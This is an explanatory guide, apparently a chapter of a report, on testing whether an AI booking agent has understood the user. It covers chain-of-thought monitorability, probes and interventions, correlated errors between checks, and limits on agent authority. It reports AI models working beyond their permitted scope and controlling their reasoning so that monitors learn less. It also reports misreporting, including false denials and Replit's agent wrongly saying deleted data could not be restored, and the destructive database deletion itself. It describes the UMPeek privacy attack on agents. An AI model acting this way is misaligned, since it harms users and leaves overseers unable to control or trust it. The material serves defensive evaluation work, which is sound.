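The check also depends on which suspicions the model generates. In BlackSwan, the same model proposes the action, lists the suspicions and judges them. Fixing the list in advance stops the model from dropping an awkward suspicion, but doesn't add any it missed, and a second model may miss the same ones. A developer who knows that the agent will book travel can add fixed items to every list, such as whether the event is still going ahead, when and where. The payment system can then block payment until the agent's log includes a search of the organisers' messages, whether or not the model flagged the date as doubtful.

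## Inspecting the agent's reasoning and its internal model of the user

An agent that has checked the conference date can still be wrong about the user. Its restatement may not reveal the error, so a tester can look at three other kinds of evidence, though not everyone has access to all of them.

| Evidence | What it could reveal in the Lisbon booking | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning the model writes before it acts | Whether the wish to arrive rested appears and changes the choice | The model's developer, and anyone the developer shows it to |
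| The agent's choices across many tasks | Whether it avoids night trains and coaches as well as night flights | Anyone who can send it requests |
| The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally | Whether they contain a state for "wants to arrive rested" | Anyone who runs the model on their own computers |

### What to look for in written reasoning

Many current models work through a task in a written chain of thought before they answer or act. In the Lisbon case, a reader should check whether it mentions the user's wish to arrive rested and whether that wish affects the choice. An agent that writes "The daytime flight costs €50 more, but the user wants to sleep, so I'll take it" appears to have acted on the wish. One that writes "The user would like to sleep. The night flight is cheapest, so I'll book it" has mentioned the wish but ignored it.

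Reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough to show whether the user's wish affected its choice, because a model may write down a reason that played no part in the choice. To test this, a developer can run the same booking many times and tell the agent about the wish in only half of the runs. If the wish changes which flight the agent picks but never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning leaves out something that affected the choice. If the wish appears in the reasoning but the agent picks the same flights either way, the wish didn't affect the choice.

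OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated cybersecurity exercises. In a subset of attempts that were especially likely to lead it out of bounds, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its reasoning, but still often attacked targets outside them. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

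### How much the reasoning leaves out

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a reader can infer facts about a model's behaviour from the record it leaves. The reader was another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, which resembled the two-condition check above, the researchers added something to the task, such as a hint, and checked whether Sol could tell that it had influenced Astra's answer. In others, Sol had to determine which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

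Readers who saw the chain of thought did substantially better than readers who saw only actions and final answers, so written reasoning is still worth reading. But Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Readers who saw everything also did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, while readers who saw only actions did better with Astra.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty and left out the evidence the reader needed. When an agent writes little, an omission is weaker evidence that it has misread the user. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Lisbon agent has misread the user. If it normally reasons at length, it might mention rest 90% of the time when it has understood and 20% of the time when it hasn't. Reasoning that doesn't mention rest then raises the chance of a misreading to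 77%. If it writes so little that these figures are 30% and 7%, the same omission raises the chance only to 36%.

In two sets of tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's even when it was as long. One set added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. Similarly, an old note about low fares could push the Lisbon agent towards the night flight while the agent mentions only the convenient airport in its reasoning. In its final answers to the health questions, Astra acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a reader should compare the reasoning with the final message.

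Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described a desk, a mug and dust floating in the light, then answered correctly.

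OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when it needs that reasoning to complete the task. This is reassuring for long, difficult plans, but choosing between two flights probably doesn't require any written reasoning. OpenAI also stresses that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. But Astra's shorter, less informative reasoning appeared without any such instruction.

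The problem may get worse with later models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same network layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

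Few people can read an agent's full reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's chain of thought for two days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. A company that rents a model may get only a summary of the reasoning, and a summary has the same weakness as a restatement.

An agent's reasoning, for those who can read it, is more useful for catching a misunderstanding than for confirming that the agent has understood. If the Lisbon agent writes "the user only cares about price", the developer has good grounds to stop the purchase. A sensible paragraph about sleep is weaker evidence of understanding, because the agent may still choose by fare.

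### Inferring the user model from choices

A tester who can't see the reasoning can still study what the agent chooses. One choice fits many possible preferences, so the tester needs further tasks that separate them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, present a method called UMPeek that does this. They define a user model as the information about a user that a system draws on when it makes a decision. UMPeek recovers this information through ordinary requests, without access to the agent's memory. Applied to travel, it would work as follows:

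1. List the choices that the task leaves to the agent, such as the time of day and the number of changes, before looking at what it does.
2. Send an ordinary request and note what the agent chooses. Ignore anything the request specified, since a daytime flight reveals nothing if the tester asked for one.
3. Turn the choice into a claim about the user model, such as "this user avoids travelling at night".
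4. Repeat the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice.
5. Switch to a task on which rival claims predict different choices. If the agent may have picked the daytime flight because it was direct, offer it a direct night coach and a daytime coach with a change.
6. Keep a claim only if enough choices support it and none contradicts it. If two incompatible claims still fit, keep neither.

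The researchers tested UMPeek on an agent running on the model Qwen3-14B with three different memory systems. Precision is the share of recovered claims that match information the system had about the user, and recall is the share of that information the method recovers. F1 combines the two. The table gives averages for a balanced sample of 3,072 cases, with up to 16 follow-up requests.

| Version of the method | Precision | F1 |
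|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Without the rule for keeping claims | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Follow-up requests in a fixed order | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No follow-up requests | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The full method and the fixed order both used about 15 follow-up requests, so the gain came from choosing requests that could distinguish between the remaining explanations. Cases where the method recovers no claim count as zero precision, so these averages may understate how often its claims are right.

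Li and colleagues then tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users and at most three requests per case. Average precision and recall were both 0.50. The researchers used only cases in which the service had definitely kept the information, so these figures don't measure how much the services remember. They also scored only one claim per case as correct, and counted any other claim as an error even if it was true of the invented user. In a separate test, the personal agent OpenClaw had kept only 28 of 206 pieces of information.

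With precision in this range, a tester should treat a recovered claim as something to investigate. Even a correct claim may not be enough to predict what the agent will do next. In the main experiment, predictions of the expected responses to three further tasks, based on the recovered claims, scored only 0.29 out of 1. The agent's picture of the user may also be wrong, so the tester still has to ask the user a question such as "Do you avoid travelling at night?"

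### The same method as an attack

Li and colleagues present UMPeek as an attack on privacy. In their scenario, the attacker is a party the agent deals with on the user's behalf, such as a service provider. An airline's booking system could send the Lisbon agent a few ordinary offers, work out that the user would pay €80 for a night's sleep, and raise the price of the daytime flight. Hiding the agent's memory wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's choices would reveal the preference.

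Two of the defences tested against UMPeek examined each response before the agent sent it. After 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much under one of them as it did with no defence, and about 90% as much under the other. This was because responses that look harmless separately can reveal a preference together. A third defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalisation, and withheld choices once they had revealed too much. This reduced the average F1 to 0.19 but made the agent less useful. On one benchmark, its task score was 0.48, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two defences.

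The trade-off is hard to avoid because booking the daytime flight both serves the user and reveals what they want. Limiting the number of requests gives only partial protection, because the results on the commercial services took no more than three requests. Developers who test with this method should use invented users or get real users' consent.

### Training a linear probe

Someone who runs the model can examine its activations directly. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one fact from the activations, such as whether the model takes the user to be a child. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They did so as follows:

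1. They collected conversations with known answers by having language models play users with particular attributes. This gave them 13,900 conversations.
2. They added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and recorded the model's activations at the end of it. Each layer of the model provided 5,120 numbers.
3. They gave each number a weight, and adjusted the weights until the formula separated one group of users, such as older adults, from the rest.
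4. They tested the formula on the 20% of conversations they had not used for training.

If *x* is the list of activations and *θ* the list of weights, the probe's estimate is

*p* = σ(*x* · *θ*)

The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

To build a probe for the Lisbon case, a researcher would need conversations with users who would pay to arrive rested and others who wouldn't. The two groups should use similar words. If only the first group writes "tired", the probe may learn to detect that word instead of the preference.

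The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the simulated users. When 19 real people used the system, accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns of conversation. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

Some of these errors may have been the chatbot's rather than the probe's. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man, and the probe indicated that the chatbot represented him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. A tester wants a probe to reveal the model's picture of the user even when that picture is wrong.

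### What an intervention adds

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether the information can affect behaviour, a researcher changes the activations and watches what the model does. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations:

*x* + *Nv*

A probe's weights give the direction of the change, and *N* sets its strength. The researchers applied this change to ten of the model's layers while it answered 30 questions per attribute. For each question, they generated two answers with opposite settings, such as "older adult" and "adolescent", then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its setting.

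They tried two kinds of probe. The first kind read the activations at the end of the added phrase, as in the steps above, and steering with these probes worked for 80% to 93% of questions. The second kind read the activations at the end of the user's last message. These probes identified the user slightly less accurately but steered the model better, working for 93% to 100% of questions. So the probe that identifies the user most accurately is not necessarily the one that best shows what the model uses when it answers.

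Before one intervention, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set its internal model of the user to low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. A wrong model of the user can therefore change the facts an agent reports as well as the option it recommends.

### Showing users the agent's picture of them

Chen and colleagues turned the probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner, which displayed the chatbot's estimate of each attribute beside the conversation. Users could correct an estimate, which triggered the intervention, and then have the chatbot answer again. Participants rated their desire to see the estimates and to use the controls at about 6 out of 7. Nearly half used the dashboard to find biased answers. One participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day trip after setting socioeconomic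 status to "low".

Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy. Most participants were students or researchers, and the system worked with only one model, which is now old. It also displayed demographic attributes, which are weak evidence of how much a particular person values sleep. A version for the Lisbon example would need to show something like "values a rested arrival: 20%", and the user would need to know whether 20% was too low.

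A company without access to activations can offer something similar. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a tool that displays personal inferences drawn from a user's exported chat history, each with a confidence level. Users can check these inferences, but a separate process produces them from the text, so they may differ from the ones the agent acts on.

### Newer ways to read a user model

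Later work has moved beyond a few demographic labels. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. As an example of a harmful belief, they describe a model that takes a user to be paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. The decoders outperformed asking the model directly and predicted how it would behave after researchers edited its internal state. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reviews related work, including a study in which Neplenbroek and colleagues found information relevant to personalisation in activations and showed that changing it affects the model.

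A probe detects only what its designer trained it to detect. In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no labelled conversations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how it works. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts so that the patterns would not depend on one context. The lens produces a ranked list of words from the activations at a given moment. While the Lisbon agent compares flights, the list might include "sleep" or "tired".

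The basic lens misses concepts that take more than one token, so it could not show "arrive rested" as a single item. Its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. A word in the list may also reflect the model's reaction rather than its picture of the user. In one example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger. While the model was reading the message, the list included "WARNING" and "dangerous". Before the model was trained as an assistant, its state at that point had seemed to be about the user.

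### Whether the information will govern this booking

Suppose a probe gives a 95% probability that the Lisbon agent represents the user as wanting rest. If the probe is reliable, the information is present in the activations, but the agent may still choose a flight by fare. If a researcher then strengthens that representation and the agent switches to the daytime flight, the representation can affect the choice, but the researcher may have made it much stronger than it is in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose the strength of their intervention by trying it on a few questions.

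The effect of an edit can also depend on the task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. An edit that changes the Lisbon agent's answer to "What does this user want?" may likewise leave its choice of flight unchanged.

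A developer should therefore intervene just before the agent selects a flight, in a copy of the booking that can't make a real payment. In this test, the daytime flight costs €50 more than the night flight, and the developer removes the state for "wants to arrive rested". If the agent switches to the night flight, the wish was probably affecting its choice. If it still picks the daytime flight, it may have had another reason, or the wish may have affected the choice through activations the developer didn't change.

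The result applies to that copy. In the live booking, the daytime fare may rise by another €20 or a long page of fare conditions may distract the agent, and the wish may no longer determine which flight it buys. The developer can repeat the test with such changes but can't cover them all. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens that works on open models, so a developer who runs one can try the test. A developer who uses a closed model would have to ask the provider to run it.

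## Combining the checks into a decision to act

An agent that has misunderstood the user can pass any one of the checks described so far, so the developer has to work out how much doubt remains after an agent passes several of them.

Suppose the user has answered the Lisbon agent's questions, and there is still a 10% chance that the agent has misread what the user wants. Buying the non-refundable ticket breaks even at a 2.5% chance of a misreading. The agent restates the task, and another model compares the restatement with the user's messages. This restatement check passes 30% of misreadings and 95% of correct readings. A third model then picks a flight from the same offers without seeing the agent's choice, and software compares the two choices. This choice check passes 20% of misreadings and 95% of correct readings.

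The table follows 1,000 such bookings.

| Stage | Misread | Read correctly | Chance of a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After passing the restatement check | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| After passing both, if the checks are independent | 6 | 812 | 0.7% |
| After passing both, if the choice check repeats every mistake | 30 | 812 | 3.6% |

If *p* is the chance of a misreading at the start, the chance after both checks is

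*p f*₁ *f*₂ / (*p f*₁ *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) *t*₁ *t*₂)

Here *f*₁ and *t*₁ are the shares of misreadings and correct readings, respectively, that pass the restatement check. Of those that pass, *f*₂ and *t*₂ are the shares that also pass the choice check. Testing the choice check by itself measures the share of *all* misreadings that pass it, which equals *f*₂ only if the checks are independent.

Asking the user costs €5. If the two checks are independent, the expected loss from buying is about €1.50, so the agent should buy. If the choice check passes every misreading that the restatement check passed, the expected loss is about €7, so the agent should ask first. In that case, the choice check has slightly raised the expected loss, because it rejected 43 correct readings and no misreadings.

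A check that repeats all these mistakes must pass at least 30% of all misreadings. A measured rate of 20% doesn't rule this out, because the developer may have measured it on misreadings that are easier to spot than the ones in real bookings. Some overlap is tolerable, since the choice check can pass up to 69% of the misreadings that got past the restatement check and still bring the chance below 2.5%.

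The agent also shouldn't treat one pass and one failure as cancelling each other out. If the checks are independent and a reading fails only the choice check, the chance that it is a misreading rises to 36%, because 80% of misreadings fail that check and only 5% of correct readings do.

### Where shared blind spots come from

Checks can share mistakes when one model does several jobs. Suppose the same model runs the Lisbon agent, judges its restatement and plays the user in tests. If the model takes "rested" to mean "in a comfortable seat", the agent books a night flight with extra legroom. Because of the same misreading, the judge rates the restatement as accurate and the simulated user approves the ticket.

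Running a model repeatedly doesn't remove such a mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers varied independently around its average for each question, so averaging removed that variation. But the averages were still wrong, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme cases. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause.

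*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

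The study also shows how this overlap leads to false passes. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had given the same answer itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Even a stronger judge may approve the Lisbon agent's mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three forecasts have errors of equal size and that correlation, averaging them is about as accurate as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number would be 2.1.

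A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. For a purchase that the user can't undo, the developer can therefore have the agent stop and ask whenever any checking model disagrees. The agent will ask more needless questions, but the majority won't outvote a single model that correctly flags a problem.

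None of these studies measured mistakes about a user's wishes, so the developer has to measure the overlap on bookings. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that the developer can adapt: of the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For the Lisbon checks, the developer can plant 100 misreadings and count how many get past each check and how many get past both. At the rates above, independent checks would let through 30 and 20, and about 6 would get past both, which is 14% of the 44 that would get past at least one. If 18 get past both, the share is 56%, and the chance of a misreading when both checks pass is about 2.2% instead of 0.7%.

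### Making the checks differ

Using a different model doesn't help if every model lacks the same fact. Suppose a conference has moved but the user's calendar still shows the old date. A restatement judge and a flight-picking model that both take the date from the calendar will approve a ticket for the old date, even if different companies made them. The developer should list what information the checks share and give at least one of them another source, such as the organisers' latest messages.

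Checking with another model is more useful when the information is complete but easy to misread. The developer should choose a model whose mistakes on planted misreadings differ from the agent's, which a different brand name doesn't guarantee. The user can check how the agent weighs fare against sleep. Ordinary software with fixed rules can confirm the passenger's name and the fare without relying on a model to interpret the request.

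Liu and colleagues combined two different checks, which helped catch agents that acted and then claimed they hadn't. A model judged the agent's final message, while software searched the agent's record of tool calls for the forbidden action. Comparing the results exposed 98 of the 115 false claims. The other 17 involved requests for information, so the record contained no forbidden action.

### Choices besides buying and refusing

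At a 3.6% chance of a misreading, the agent doesn't have to choose between buying the ticket and abandoning the task.

| Choice | In the Lisbon booking | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible first step | Buy a refundable ticket | The user misses the cancellation deadline |
| Held booking | Reserve the fare for 24 hours | The hold lapses before the user replies |
| Spending limit | Let the agent spend up to €150 | It buys the wrong ticket for €140 |
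| Delay | Wait for the organisers to confirm the date | The fare rises or the flight sells out |
| Handing over | Fill in the booking and let the user pay | The user pays for the wrong date |

The best choice depends on how much it costs to keep the decision open. A free hold is nearly always worth taking. A refundable ticket that costs less than about €4.60 extra is better than a €5 question, provided the user would notice a mistake in time. A delay with a 20% chance of a €40 fare increase costs €8 on average, so the agent should wait only if it expects to learn something worth more than €8.

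A spending limit is useful even when nobody expects the agent to overspend. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5 million in tasks where they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

Replit, which makes tools for building software with AI, sells a product, Missions, that gives a group of agents this kind of limited authority (Replit, 2026). The user sets a goal, a budget and other boundaries, and the product asks what would count as success. If the goal is ten paying customers, it might ask whether paid trials count. In the company's example, agents built a monitoring platform in two days within a $3,000 budget. The budget limits the user's loss, but agents that misread the user could still waste the whole budget.

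A developer can also extend an agent's authority in stages. The Lisbon agent might begin by holding fares, move on to refundable tickets, and buy non-refundable ones only after it has passed enough test cases. SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, recommends giving agents minimal permissions until they prove reliable. It gave this advice after Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's database.

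### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent. He had declared a code freeze, forbidding it to change anything without his permission. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

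The instruction was hard to misread. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent later acknowledged being told to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to SFist (2025), it also admitted disregarding a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent may have misjudged which data its command would affect, because testing and the live app used the same database, which Lemkin hadn't known either. But the freeze covered every change, so the command violated it whichever database the agent meant to change. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin reporting another violation of the freeze on 20 July, after the deletion.

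The record therefore fits the agent disregarding its instructions better than misunderstanding them, but doesn't prove that it disregarded them. Much of the evidence comes from the agent's answers to accusing questions, and the agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data. Its ability to repeat a rule afterwards doesn't show that the rule was in its context when it ran the command. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Accounts also differ on what his eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them with the code freeze, while in The Register's report he mentions them after complaining about invented data.

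This agent would probably have passed a restatement check, because it could state the rule. An approval step enforced by the platform would have held the deletion command until Lemkin consented. Lemkin had asked for such a step only in his instructions, and the agent could still run the command without it.

After the deletion, Replit began separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. But when a user publishes an app, the platform applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including table deletions. The user therefore still needs to see what will be deleted before approving publication.

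In a similar-looking case, the agent broke no order. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys online infrastructure. He forgot to upload the file describing what already existed, so Claude created duplicates. When he supplied the file, he expected Claude to continue removing the duplicates, but it destroyed everything the file described, including another live site and 2.5 years of records, which Amazon later restored. A plan that named the other site would have given Grigorev a chance to stop the deletion. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

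### Limiting an agent that has understood

Newer models can still exceed their authority. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

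Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. The Lisbon agent needs the same balance. It should look for another airline if the daytime flight has sold out, but it shouldn't look for another card if the payment system refuses the user's card.

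These reports don't establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra understood the limits it crossed. The evidence is clearer for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that model sometimes recognised that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model's reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

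Even a small rate of such behaviour can cancel the benefit of good checks. Suppose the restatement and choice checks reduce the Lisbon agent's chance of misreading the user to 0.7%, but in 2% of bookings it understands the user and still buys a ticket it has no authority to buy. The chance of a bad purchase is then about 2.7%, which is above the break-even point, and more checks of the agent's understanding can't reduce the 2%.

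The payment system should list what the agent may buy and refuse everything else, whether or not the agent considers a purchase harmless. For a flight booking, for example, it could allow one payment of up to €150 for the exact flight the user approved. The agent should have no other card and no way to change the limit.

OpenAI also found GPT-6.1 Astra less reliable at explaining what it had done, so the user should confirm the purchase directly with the airline or the card company. When a developer switches the agent to a new model, the agent should start again with narrow permissions, because the old model's good record doesn't justify trusting the new one. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits.

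### The checks compared

| Check | What it tests | Typical false pass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Whether the agent notices a gap in the request | It asks a sensible question, then ignores the answer | About €5 worth of attention in the Lisbon example |
| Preference elicitation | How the user weighs fare against rest | The user's answer depends on the wording | Several minutes of the user's time |
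| Memory review | Whether saved notes match what the user said | An accurate note still leads the agent to overgeneralise | Time to trace each note and test its effect |
| Restatement | The agent's stated interpretation | It describes the wish correctly and acts on another | A minute or so of careful reading |
| Approval | Whether the user accepts this exact action | The user clicks without reading or has the wrong date | An interruption for each purchase |
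| Cases with known answers | Whether the agent chooses as the user would | The cases omit the situation that later arises | Many cases, with answers from the user |
| Fact check | Whether the action's assumptions are true | Every source repeats the same outdated fact | Extra running costs and some delay |
| Written reasoning | Whether the wish appears to affect the plan | The agent mentions rest but chooses by fare | Access to the full reasoning |
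| Probes and interventions | Whether the model represents the wish and uses it | The effect appears in the test but not in the live booking | Access to the model's internals and specialist work |
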